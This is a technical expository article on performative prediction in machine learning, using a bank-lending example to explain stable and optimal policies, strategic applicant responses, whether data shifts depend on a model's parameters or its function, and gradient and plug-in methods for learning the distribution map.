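# Performative policy learning: treating the deployed policy, not its parameters, as the cause of changes in the data

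## How a deployed policy changes its own data

Performative policy learning is the branch of machine learning that studies decision rules that change the data used to retrain them. Lending is the standard example. A bank fits a rule to its records of past borrowers and uses it to decide who gets a loan. Applicants work out roughly what the rule rewards, and some rearrange their finances before they apply. The bank's next batch of records describes people who have already reacted to the rule, and if the bank fits a new rule to those records, people will react to that one too. Ordinary supervised learning instead assumes that the training data and all future cases come from the same fixed population.

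The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A performative utterance carries out an action rather than describing something. For example, saying "I promise" makes a promise. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the word into machine learning in *Performative Prediction*, where it refers to predictions that influence the outcome they predict.

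Economists raised this worry much earlier. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then the graph of outcome against forecast must meet the diagonal at some point. At that point the forecast equals the outcome it causes.

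### The bank's problem

Each loan applicant has features x, such as income, debts and the share of savings held in cash. A policy π is a function from features to a decision, or to the probability of one. For example, if π(x) = 0.8, the bank lends to people with features x 80% of the time. The computer stores the policy as a parameter vector θ, a list of numbers such as the weights of a neural network, and π_θ is the policy those numbers define. A loss measures how badly a model does on a single record z, usually a person's features and outcome. Training means finding the θ with the lowest average loss.

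For a lender the natural score is money. Chen, Chen and Li (2024), in *Practical Performative Policy Learning with Strategic Agents*, treat the loan as a medical trial treats a drug. Let Y(1) be the bank's revenue from an applicant if it lends and Y(0) its revenue if it refuses, which is zero. The conditional treatment effect is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x],

the average difference that lending makes among people with features x. If the population never changed, the best policy would be simple: lend wherever τ(x) is positive.

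Suppose half the applicants hold mostly cash, and lending to them earns 100 each. The other half hold mostly stocks, and lending to them loses 60 each. A policy that lends only to cash holders should earn 50 per applicant, going by the old records. Now the bank announces it, and two in five of the stock holders sell up and move into cash. If the change makes them as likely to repay as the people who held cash all along, 70% of applicants now bring in 100 each and the policy earns 70. The difference is the work of performativity, the effect of deploying a model or policy on the data that arrive afterwards. The quantity the bank should care about is the performative value,

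V(π) = E[π(x)τ(x)],

where x comes from the population as it is once people have responded to π. Chen and colleagues also give the unhappy version, in which a badly designed policy encourages applicants to hold more risky assets and pushes defaults up.

Perdomo and colleagues set up the same problem for prediction. Their distribution map D(θ) is the rule that gives the distribution of records after a model with parameters θ goes into use. The performative risk is the expected loss on those records:

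PR(θ) = E over z from D(θ) of loss(z; θ).

The parameters appear twice here, once in the loss and once in the source of the data. Their bank example does not depend on applicants gaming the model. The bank predicts that someone is likely to default and so charges them a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues think the bank could perhaps fix this by predicting default separately for each interest rate. They think applicants who change their finances in response to the model are a harder problem, because the correlations in the old records stop holding.

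Reactions to a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and arranges follow-up care for them. If the care works, the patients stay at home and the prediction turns out wrong.

### Stable and optimal solutions

The usual response to changing data is repeated retraining: deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model to them, and repeat. In symbols,

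θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises E over z from D(θ_t) of loss(z; θ).

If repeated retraining converges, it converges to a performatively stable model, one that is best for the distribution it induces, so further retraining leaves it unchanged. This is not, in general, the performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk of all candidates.

We can see the gap in an example where a bank's policy is a single number θ, the size of the loan it offers everyone. The bank earns z per unit lent, and funding the loan costs θ²/2, so its loss is θ²/2 − θz, where a negative loss is a profit. Suppose larger loans give applicants more reason to put their finances in order, so after deployment z = 1 + 0.25θ.

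| Deployed θ | Resulting z | θ after retraining | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.750 |
| 1.25 | 1.3125 | 1.3125 | −0.859 |
| 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | −0.889 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

With z held fixed, the loss is lowest at θ = z, so each round of retraining sets θ to the last observed z. Starting from θ = 0, the bank moves θ to 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and on towards 4/3, and each round leaves a quarter of the remaining distance. If the slope were above 1 instead of 0.25, θ would grow without bound. In general, retraining is guaranteed to converge only when the data respond weakly enough. But z changes with θ, and substituting z = 1 + 0.25θ into the loss gives 0.25θ² − θ, which is lowest at θ = 2.

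A bank making loans of 2 would have trouble keeping them at that size. It would observe z = 1.5, and a loan of 1.5 would look better on those records, with an expected profit of 1.125. If the bank cut its loans to 1.5, z would drop to 1.375 and the profit to about 0.94, less than before the cut.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference as one between learning, which means doing well on the data as they stand, and steering, which means moving the data somewhere more favourable. Going from 4/3 to 2 makes the bank 0.222 worse off on the data as they stand at 4/3, but the bank also gains 0.333 because z rises, and retraining does not take that gain into account.

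Perdomo and colleagues introduced the distinction with an example that has the same algebra. A coin's chance of heads is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where the feature X is 1 or −1, and a model predicts 1/2 + θX under squared error. ε measures how strongly the prediction shifts the chance of heads. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = 1 and ε = 0.25, these are 4/3 and 2, although no real coin could have so large a μ. The optimal prediction is further from 1/2 than the stable one because a prediction further from 1/2 makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict.

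In *Introduction to Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) set μ to zero and get a worse result. Retraining now converges to the stable point θ = 0, which predicts a probability of 1/2 for everyone. The performative risk is 0.25 + (1 − 2ε)θ², so for any ε between 1/2 and 1, this stable point has the highest risk of any model in the class.

The bank could not discover this from its own data. It can check that a model is stable by fitting a new model to the current records and seeing whether it gets the old one back. But to check that a model is optimal, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the bank would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that its own deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

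### How people respond: strategic classification

Predicting D requires an account of how people respond to the policy. Researchers on spam filtering and intrusion detection had already used game theory to model their opponents when *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied the same kind of reasoning to people who face decisions about jobs, schooling or health. In its model, an institution publishes a classifier f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). A person with features x then picks the features x′ that maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), the benefit from the rule minus the cost of changing. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person moves only if some accepted x′ costs less than 2 to reach, and an accepted person stays put. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. Perdomo and colleagues use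 the model to construct the distribution map by drawing a person from the original population, computing their best response, and recording the new features with the old outcome. The institution's best move in the game is then the performative optimum. The model assumes that the institution knows the cost function and that people optimise without error. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) acknowledges that real individuals are unlikely to play exact best responses.

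In that recipe, "with the old outcome" means that people change only how they look, like the parents in Hardt and colleagues' example who buy an attic full of unread books because a school's admission rule counts books in the home. If applicants in the lending example behave this way, the bank still loses 60 on each stock holder who moved into cash. The policy earns 38 per applicant, compared with the 50 expected from the old records and the 70 that genuine improvement would have brought. The average effect of lending to a cash holder falls from 100 to about 54.

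Chen and colleagues assume the benign case, in which applicants make real changes and τ(x) stays the same whatever the policy. This is a strong assumption, because it requires a person who moved into cash last month to be as good a risk as one who has always held it. Under this assumption, only the mix of applicants changes, which statisticians call covariate shift. If the assumption fails, the relation between features and outcomes changes too (concept shift), and the bank has to relearn τ as well as the mix.

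### Changes that would have happened anyway

Applicants' finances also change for reasons unrelated to the bank's rule. In a recession, people lose their jobs and run down their savings whatever the bank does. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts exogenous, and call those caused by a deployed model endogenous. D(θ) covers only endogenous shifts. Perdomo and colleagues require that the same model produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed, so D(θ) cannot depend on the date or on earlier models. A recession violates this requirement, and so do applicants who act on what they remember of last year's rule.

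The bank's records can change even when no applicant does. Fybish and Susnjak mention datasets that contain only approved loans. The bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, so a stricter policy produces records of safer borrowers from the same population.

If defaults rise in the year after the bank adopts a new rule, the rise alone is weak evidence that the rule caused it. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, observe that standard tools for detecting drift in data register a change without distinguishing its causes. They propose an experiment that splits the range of a feature into blocks and, for some or all incoming cases, replaces the model's predictions with a checkerboard of labels. After a set number of cases, the experiment swaps the labels. If predictions draw in more cases of the kind they favour,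 a block should fill up while it carries the favoured label and not while it carries the other, and a statistical test compares the two. The effects of a recession would not be expected to follow the timing of the swaps.

The test worked well on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, and better when the labels stayed in place for longer. It still raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs with no performative effect, a high rate for a test at the 1% level. For the trials on more realistic datasets, the researchers had to add the performative drift themselves because they knew of no dataset in which anyone had detected it. To use the method, a bank would have to decide some applications by a pattern that ignores whether the person can repay. It couldn't limit this to a handful of applications, because detection gets weaker as more cases go to the ordinary model.

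### What the distribution depends on

In all of these definitions, the data is a function of θ. Perdomo and colleagues define D on the set of model parameters, then a few lines later describe it as a mapping from the predictive model to a distribution, as though the parameters and the model were interchangeable. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that they use θ for both. This does no harm for the one-number bank, because values of θ and loan offers correspond one to one.

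Treating the parameters θ as the intervention is harder to justify when the policy is a neural network with a million weights, because applicants don't respond to individual weights. Chen and colleagues hold that it is incorrect as well as inefficient, because people deal with the function π_θ. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) had already moved partway toward this view by studying cases in which the model affects a person's outcome only through the prediction that person receives. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (July 2026) still has the distribution depend on θ, through an unknown function β(θ) that the learner must estimate. This leaves open whether the distribution D should be a function of the stored numbers θ, the policy π that they compute, or only the part of π that a given applicant could encounter.

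## Whether people respond to the function or to its parameters

The case for treating the policy as the cause begins with what a loan applicant can come across. The bank approves or refuses her. She may also find out, from friends, a consultant or the bank itself, what would have happened if she had applied with different finances. Each of these is a value of π_θ at some set of features. In the best-response model of strategic classification, as Chen and colleagues write it, a person with fixed features v, such as her age, and manipulable features u₀, such as her split between cash and stocks, chooses

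u′ = the u that maximises π_θ(u, v) − c‖u − u₀‖,

where c is the cost per unit of change. The parameters θ enter this calculation only through π_θ(u, v), her chance of a loan.

Now suppose that two parameter vectors, θ and θ′, compute the same function. They treat every applicant alike, whatever she does to her finances, and nobody outside the bank could tell which one it was using. If people respond only to what they come across, both vectors must lead to the same data, so D(θ) = D(θ′) whenever π_θ = π_θ′. That lets us define D̃(π) as the distribution that follows the deployment of any parameter vector that computes π, since it makes no difference which one we pick, and write

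D(θ) = D̃(π_θ).

The parameters affect the data only through the function. A policy-conditioned model is a learned estimate of D̃ that takes the policy's behaviour as input.

This approach depends on the premise that people respond only to a policy's outputs. Many researchers accept it, including some who write the distribution as a function of the parameters, D(θ). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define the distribution map on parameter vectors, but they say that individual predictions can change behaviour. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, remark that people are unlikely to react to particular parameters unless most of them are data scientists, and expect them to react to something like a credit score instead. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, made the distribution a function of the model's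 predictions and argued that none of the big applications justifies making it sensitive to parameters. Chen and colleagues object more strongly, calling it "not only inefficient but also incorrect" to treat θ as the intervention.

### Different numbers, same policy

A very small network is enough to show the inefficiency. Suppose the bank sets the size of each loan from the applicant's savings x, using two hidden units:

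f(x) = a₁·relu(w₁x) + a₂·relu(w₂x),

where relu(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. With (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) = (1, 2, 3, 1), the bank lends 2x + 3x, or five times the applicant's savings.

| Network | (w₁, a₁, w₂, a₂) | Loan | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2, 3, 1) | 5x | 0 |
| Hidden units swapped | (3, 1, 1, 2) | 5x | 3.16 |
| Average of original and swapped | (2, 1.5, 2, 1.5) | 6x | 1.58 |
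| First unit rescaled by 1,000 | (1000, 0.002, 3, 1) | 5x | 999 |
| Original, a₁ raised by 0.1 | (1, 2.1, 3, 1) | 5.1x | 0.1 |
| Rescaled, a₁ raised by 0.1 | (1000, 0.102, 3, 1) | 105x | 999 |

The formula adds the hidden units together, so swapping them doesn't change the function, but it moves θ by √10. Multiplying w₁ by some positive α and dividing a₁ by α also leaves the function unchanged, because relu(αz) = α·relu(z). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives both symmetries for a hidden layer of any width. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings, all with the same function. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list similar redundancies in many common network components, including the attention layers of transformers.

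The bank has deployed the original network, recorded how applicants responded, and wants to predict the response to other networks. If it assumes that nearby parameter vectors get similar responses, it will treat the average network as a closer match to the original than the swapped one, although the swapped one would produce exactly the same loans as the original. If it has records for both the original and the swapped network and interpolates between them, it will predict that the average network gets the response to loans of 5x, although loans under that network would be 6x. The effect of a given step in θ also depends on which of the equivalent vectors the bank starts from. Raising a₁ by 0.1 adds 2% to every loan in the original network and multiplies every loan by 21 in the rescaled one.

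Swaps and rescalings don't account for all the redundancy in ReLU networks. For example, relu(ax + b) is zero for every x when (a, b) is (0, 0) and when it is (0, −1), but no swap or rescaling turns one pair into the other. The redundancy is simpler in networks built from tanh units, which have a smooth S-shaped response. Zhao and colleagues cite proofs from the early 1990s that, under certain conditions, two such networks with the same function differ only in the order and signs of their units.

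We also have to decide which inputs two policies must agree on to count as the same. Suppose two policies agree on every applicant in the bank's records, but one doubles the loan for anyone who holds all their savings in cash, which nobody currently does. Some applicants might move their savings into cash to get the larger loan. So the two policies would need to agree on every set of features that someone could reach, not just those in the bank's records. Mofakhami and colleagues measure the difference between two models by averaging over the population as it was before any deployment. These two policies are at distance zero on that measure, so the theory would require them to produce the same data.

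A tiny change in θ can also flip many decisions. Suppose the bank approves anyone who keeps at least a share θ of their savings in cash, and a third of applicants keep exactly 60%. Raising θ from 0.6 to 0.601 would make the bank reject all of them. But if they can easily move money, each will shift another 0.1% of their savings into cash, and the new records will barely differ from the old. In this case, the change in θ predicts how much the data will change better than the number of changed decisions does. Whether comparing policies as functions is an improvement over comparing their parameters therefore depends on how one measures the difference between functions.

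Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a jump of another kind. Their model predicts a single number θ for everyone, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, θ alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The parameter and the function are the same thing here, so the jump comes from how people respond, and writing D̃(π) in place of D(θ) does not smooth it.

### Is the parameter notation wrong?

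"Incorrect" is too strong if it refers to the notation D(θ). Once the bank has fixed its architecture, each θ determines one function and each function leads to one distribution, so D is well defined as the composition of those two maps. Perdomo and colleagues describe D(θ) causally, as the result of an intervention that sets the parameters to θ, which also sets the function.

Chen and Li, in *Practical Performative Policy Learning*, a set of slides on the same work, put the complaint more mildly. They call the notation D(θ) "somewhat misleading" because it leaves out the form of the function, and ask how a network's parameters could have any causal power apart from its architecture. Parameters have no such power, but Perdomo and colleagues don't assume they do, since their θ always belongs to a given family of models f_θ. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that letting D depend on the exact θ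 is strictly more general, because it allows identical functions to produce different data. On this view, the factorisation is an extra assumption about D(θ), and someone who accepts it can still write D(θ) as a reparametrisation of D̃. Both conventions are in current use. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) defines the map on parameter vectors, and *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) defines it on predictors.

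That reply settles whether D(θ) exists, but the objection still has force because the reply doesn't help anyone learn D(θ). Suppose a bank replaces its two-unit network with a one-unit network, a·relu(wx), with (w, a) = (5, 1). The loans are still 5x, but the new parameter vector has two entries and the old one had four, so no distance between them is defined. This case is realistic, since *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) mentions pruning and compression as settings in which different architectures compute the same function. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a distribution map recorded as a function of θ fixes one interpretation of θ, and the institution can't change the architecture afterwards. A map recorded as a function of the policy's behaviour would still apply after the change.

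Chen and colleagues also object that θ varies too little. If the bank deploys 50 policies to 1,000 applicants each, it has 50,000 records but only 50 values of θ, each of which may have a million entries. Replacing θ with π doesn't solve this serious problem, because 50 deployments involve at most 50 functions, and a function is no simpler than a vector. Chen and Li acknowledge that the change also creates a new difficulty, since the learner now needs the gradient of one function with respect to another. The gain in data comes from the further assumption that each applicant responds only to her own evaluation vector, which contains the policy's outputs for her at every value of the features she can change. Different applicants then supply different inputs even under a single policy.

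Izzo and colleagues get a similar saving without giving up θ. They assume that the population reacts to a few summary numbers s, which the institution can calculate from θ and the state of the population. By the chain rule, the effect of θ on the data is the effect of s on the data multiplied by the effect of θ on s. The institution can work out the effect of θ on s from its own model, so it has to estimate only the effect of s on the data from deployments. With a million weights and three summary numbers, it has to estimate the effects of three quantities instead of a million.

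Using θ also has some merit when the bank only wants to know which small change to make next. A single training run usually moves the parameters in small steps and is unlikely to jump to a swapped copy of the network. The rate at which the data respond to each parameter is meaningful near the current θ, provided the policy and the response both vary smoothly. Swapped copies cause problems mainly when the bank pools records from networks it trained separately, or tries to predict the response to a policy far from any it has used.

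### Linear scores

With a linear score, the distinction between θ and the function largely disappears. Let the score be θᵀx, a weighted sum of the applicant's features. If no feature is itself a weighted sum of the others, two different weight vectors must give somebody different scores, so weights and functions correspond one to one. Distances match up too:

E[(θᵀx − θ′ᵀx)²] = (θ − θ′)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ′), where Σ = E[xxᵀ].

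The average squared difference in scores therefore lies between λ_min‖θ − θ′‖² and λ_max‖θ − θ′‖², where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ. When the features are not redundant, λ_min is positive, and small differences in scores imply small differences in weights. If the features are cash, stocks and their total, for example, λ_min is zero, and the weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) give every applicant the same score. If two features nearly duplicate each other, λ_min is close to zero, and quite different weights can give almost the same scores.

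Perdomo and colleagues ran their credit simulations on a rule of this kind, and their applicants do seem to respond to the parameters. Each applicant wants a low predicted default score θᵀx′ and pays a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for changing x to x′. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

x′ = x − εθ

for the features that people can change. But θ is also the slope of the score, the amount by which it rises per unit of each feature. Anyone who knew the function would find the same slope without seeing the weights.

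The correspondence holds for scores but not for decisions. If the bank refuses everyone whose score is above zero, doubling all the weights, including the constant term, does not change the decision for any given set of features, but the simulated applicants would move twice as far. The simulation therefore assumes that people respond to the score and not just to whether they get the loan.

The same reasoning can also apply when the score is nonlinear in x. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) uses models of the form θᵀφ(x), where φ is a fixed transformation of the features. The score is still linear in θ, so φ(x) takes the place of x in the argument. In a neural network, the hidden layers act as φ, but training changes them too, so the redundancy returns.

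### Sensitivity to functions and to parameters

The main convergence result for retraining relies on sensitivity, a bound on how far the distribution can move per unit of change in the deployed model. Perdomo and colleagues call D ε-sensitive if, for all θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the records must move to turn one distribution into the other. The stated justification is that similar predictive models should lead to similar distributions, but the formula measures how similar the models' parameters are.

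An assumption about functions can deliver this one. Let d be a distance between policies, and suppose that the population responds smoothly to the policy and the policy varies smoothly with its parameters:

W₁(D̃(π), D̃(π′)) ≤ L·d(π, π′) and d(π_θ, π_θ′) ≤ K‖θ − θ′‖.

Combining the two gives W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ LK‖θ − θ′‖, so D is ε-sensitive with ε = LK. *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks* (2019) describes it as well known that a suitable K exists for ReLU networks over a bounded range of parameters and inputs.

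The word "locally" matters. In the loan example, with savings between 0 and 1 and d the largest difference between two loans, K is the length of the longest parameter vector the bank allows. If the bank sets no limit, there is no K, and no population that responds to the policy can be ε-sensitive in θ. Take two networks that differ only in a₁, by an amount δ. In both, multiply w₁ by α and divide a₁ by α. Neither function changes, but the parameter vectors are now only δ/α apart, so under ε-sensitivity the two resulting distributions are at most εδ/α apart. This holds however large α is, so the distance must be zero. Changing a₁ to zero in this way, and then a₂, shows that every network leads to the same data as a bank that lends nothing.

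Researchers can avoid this by restricting θ to a bounded set, as *Partially Performative Prediction* does. But ε then depends on the size of the set. If a bank's software limits how large a weight can be, for example, ε depends on that limit, which is unrelated to how strongly applicants respond.

But sensitivity in θ doesn't imply sensitivity in function space. An ε-sensitive D could assign the original network and its swapped copy distributions up to 3.16ε apart, even though the two make identical loans. The factorisation rules that out, but nearly identical functions can still have distant parameters. Mofakhami and colleagues use a one-parameter model whose slope is proportional to 2 + tanh(θ), which is 2.99991 at θ = 5 and 3.00000 to five decimal places at θ = 10. If a population's average savings rise by exactly θ units after deployment, D is 1-sensitive in θ, but average savings differ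 by five units between these two models while 2 + tanh(θ) differs by only 0.00009. The mismatch gets worse as θ grows, so no finite L is large enough.

Larger networks have the same problem. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proved that the outputs of some sequences of networks shrink uniformly to zero even though every sequence of weights that produces those outputs is unbounded. The proof assumes only that the activation function is not constant and has a bounded slope.

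### When people read the parameters

Kehrenberg and colleagues observe that D(θ), taken literally, means people can base their choices on the exact parameter values. They think this is unrealistic in most situations, because institutions usually keep their models private. But a bank could publish its weights or source code.

Publishing the policy doesn't by itself break the factorisation. Chen and colleagues assume that the institution releases its policy, and note that when it doesn't, consultants and crowdsourced websites try to reverse-engineer the rule from past decisions. They recover an approximate copy of the function. Someone with the real weights can calculate the function exactly for any set of features. If they use the weights only for that, the data still depend only on π.

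The factorisation fails if people respond to how the rule is written. Suppose the bank publishes a scorecard with features for cash, stocks and their total. An applicant who reads the weights (1, 1, 0) might sell stocks because the bank rewards cash, though this wouldn't change the score. An applicant who reads (0, 0, 1), which gives the same scores, is less likely to make that mistake. Or suppose a published formula gives marital status a weight in one line and cancels it in another. Some people might refuse to apply because the bank appears to score them on their marriage, even though marital status doesn't affect anyone's result.

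Complexity could also matter. Chen and colleagues argue that people may be unable to optimise against a complicated function even when the institution discloses it in full. This is a reason to doubt that only the function matters, since a page of rules and a million weights might produce the same decisions, but applicants would find it much easier to work out from the page what to change. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each person compares the policy's outputs at a short list of options. This is reasonable if consultants supply the outputs, but less so if applicants have to work them out from the code.

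In such cases the policy and whatever the bank discloses about it together cause the change in the data, and the more general D(θ) can represent effects that D̃(π) leaves out. Even then, most differences between parameter vectors would be irrelevant. For example, a person who downloads the bank's network has no reason to care about the order of its hidden units.

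## Learning a distribution map indexed by parameters

With repeated retraining, the one-number bank settles on a loan of 4/3, although a loan of 2 would earn more. To reach 2, the bank must learn how z responds to θ, which means learning at least part of the distribution map D(θ). Most methods for learning this map treat the parameters as the cause of changes in the data. These methods suit a bank with one number to set, but they become harder to carry out as the number of parameters grows.

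### The two-term gradient

Suppose the bank deploys θ and then uses the resulting records to score another model, θ′. The expected loss is the decoupled performative risk,

DPR(θ, θ′) = E over z from D(θ) of loss(z; θ′).

The performative risk PR(θ) is DPR(θ, θ). Changing θ changes both arguments, so the gradient has two terms:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇_θ loss(z; θ)] + ∫ loss(z; θ) ∇_θ p(z; θ) dz,

where p(z; θ) is the probability density of the records that θ brings about. The fixed-data term, on the left, is the rate at which the loss would change if the records stayed the same. Ordinary training uses this term alone. The shift term, on the right, is the rate at which the loss changes because the records do.

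The bank can estimate the fixed-data term by averaging over its records. It can't do that with the shift term as written, because the integral isn't weighted by p. The log-derivative identity gets round this. The derivative of log p is ∇p/p, so ∇p = p∇log p, and the shift term becomes

E[loss(z; θ) ∇_θ log p(z; θ)],

which is an average over records the bank already has. A record with a high loss counts against any change in θ that would make such records more common.

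For the one-number bank, the fixed-data term is 0.75θ − 1 and the shift term is −0.25θ. At the stable point, θ = 4/3, the fixed-data term is zero, so retraining leaves θ unchanged. The shift term there is −1/3, which means a slightly larger loan would lower the loss. The two terms sum to zero at θ = 2.

### Performative gradient descent

To use the formula, the bank needs ∇log p, which depends on how the data respond to θ. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, assume that the learner knows the family the distribution belongs to and has to estimate only how its parameters move. Their main case is a Gaussian with a fixed variance σ² and an unknown mean μ(θ). In one dimension,

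∇_θ log p(z; θ) = μ′(θ)(z − μ(θ))/σ².

The average of the current records estimates μ(θ). The slope μ′(θ) requires a comparison between deployments.

The algorithm, performative gradient descent, begins with a few ordinary gradient steps that use only the fixed-data term. After each deployment it stores θ and the average record. It then computes how θ and the average changed between each of the last H deployments and the current one, and uses least squares to fit the slopes that best predict the changes in the average from the changes in θ. From then on it uses both terms of the gradient and updates the slopes after every deployment.

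Suppose the one-number bank has offered loans of 0 and 1 and observed z = 1 and z = 1.25. It correctly estimates the slope as 0.25. With a step size of 1, the next loans are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and each step halves the distance to 2. At 1.5, the fixed-data term is 0.125, which alone would lower the loan, but the shift term is −0.375, so the loan rises to 1.75.

Noise makes the slope harder to estimate. If each estimated mean can be off by δ and the last step had length s, the slope can be off by 2δ/s, plus an error proportional to s when μ is curved. Steps get shorter as the algorithm approaches the optimum, so the slope estimate gets worse as the gradient gets small. For this reason, the algorithm in the convergence theorem stops once the gradient falls below a threshold. The theorem covers a single parameter, a one-dimensional Gaussian and a convex performative risk.

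The 2021 experiments were all simulations. In one, a seller sets the prices of five goods, and demand for each falls as its price rises. If demand were fixed, a higher price would always bring in more revenue, so full retraining sets every price to the maximum allowed. Performative gradient descent found the best prices. In a spam-filtering problem, its loss was about 9% lower than with repeated gradient descent, which uses only the fixed-data term. In a linear regression with a wide gap between the stable and optimal points, its loss was less than a tenth as large.

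*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (July 2026) gives a case in which the 2021 algorithm cannot start learning. If the fixed-data term is zero at the first model, the early steps don't move θ, so there are no differences from which to estimate a slope. The paper's own method creates these differences by deploying θ, then raising and lowering each of the n parameters slightly in turn, which takes 2n + 1 deployments for each gradient step. The learner must still know the family of distributions, for example that daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, but the mapping β(θ) from prices to expected sales can be any sufficiently smooth function.

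The method provably approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, even if the performative risk is not convex, but that point may not be the global optimum. Reducing the gradient to size ε takes a number of samples proportional to n^2.5/ε^5, compared with n^1.5/ε^4 for the 2021 algorithm when that algorithm works. The new rate is no better than that of derivative-free optimisation, which perturbs the model, uses only the resulting average loss and requires no knowledge of the distribution. In the simulations, though, the new method converged faster and more consistently than derivative-free optimisation. A variant saves work by reusing old slopes and refreshing them one at a time, but it has no convergence proof.

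### Modelling how each record moves

The log-derivative form requires a formula for p, and few banks could write down the distribution of their applicants' finances. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, model the movement of each record instead. In their push-forward model, a person starts with features u, drawn from a population that no model has affected, and ends up with z = φ(u; θ). For a linear shift, z = u + Πθ, where the matrix Π says how much each feature moves per unit of each parameter. The chain rule gives the shift term directly:

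Πᵀ E[∇_z loss(z; θ)].

The distribution of u has dropped out. The learner needs to know or estimate Π, and the rest is an average over observed records.

This estimate is also much less noisy than the log-derivative estimate. In the one-number bank, z = u + 0.25θ and the loss changes by −θ per unit of z, so every record gives exactly −0.25θ, which is −1/3 at θ = 4/3. If z is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the log-derivative estimate from one record is also −1/3 on average, but with a standard deviation of 0.52.

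The gap in variance widens with the number of features d. Cyffers and colleagues calculated the variances for estimating the mean of a Gaussian under squared error. When the model already matches the mean, the log-derivative estimate has (d² + 6d + 8)/4 times the variance of the push-forward estimate, or 2,652 times for 100 features. A standard way to reduce the variance is to subtract a constant from every loss, which doesn't change the estimate's average because ∇log p averages to zero. With the best constant, the ratio for 100 features is still 51.

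For a linear classifier, the push-forward model also shows when gradient descent can be trusted to find the optimum. Suppose that people in the favoured class stay put, and people in the other class move from u to u + Πθ without changing their true label. Their score becomes

uᵀθ + θᵀΠθ.

If θᵀΠθ is never negative, moving can only raise their scores, which makes the two classes harder to tell apart. The same condition makes the performative risk convex for common losses such as the logistic loss, however strongly people respond. Earlier convexity results required a weak response. The pricing problem also has a convex performative risk at any strength of response, if demand falls as prices rise.

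Cyffers and colleagues also estimated Π from past deployments by regressing the observed shifts on θ. They expect this to take about as many deployments as there are features. The method has no convergence guarantee, but in their simulations it performed about as well as when Π was known.

A linear shift is a natural assumption for the applicants who move from x to x − εθ in response to a linear score, but it is harder to defend for a neural network. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) points out that strategic classification produces linear shifts only under linear decision rules.

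### Fitting the whole map first

Gradient methods learn the distribution map only near the current model. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, separate learning the map from optimising the model. The learner first deploys parameter vectors drawn at random from a wide range and records the resulting data. It then searches a "distribution atlas", a family of candidate maps D_β indexed by a few numbers β, for the map that best fits those data. Finally, it minimises the performative risk predicted by the fitted map, which requires no further deployments.

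They illustrate the method with a coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction θ, a number between 0 and 1. Let the true chance be 0.5 + 0.1θ + 0.2θ², and suppose the learner uses an atlas without the squared term, 0.5 + βθ. With enough predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fitted β is 0.25.

| Method | Prediction | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | 0.649 | 0.228 |
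| Plug-in, atlas without the squared term | 0.75 | 0.219 |
| Performative optimum | 1 | 0.200 |

The atlas is wrong and the method still beats retraining, though it closes only a third of the gap.

The general guarantee has the same two sources of error. Let M be the largest difference, over all θ, between the true performative risk and the risk predicted by the atlas's best-fitting map. Let S be the largest difference between the risks predicted by that map and by the one fitted to finite data. The fitted map is then off by at most M + S at any θ. The error can make the chosen model look better than it is by up to M + S, and the true optimum look worse by the same amount, so

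PR(chosen) − PR(optimal) ≤ 2(M + S).

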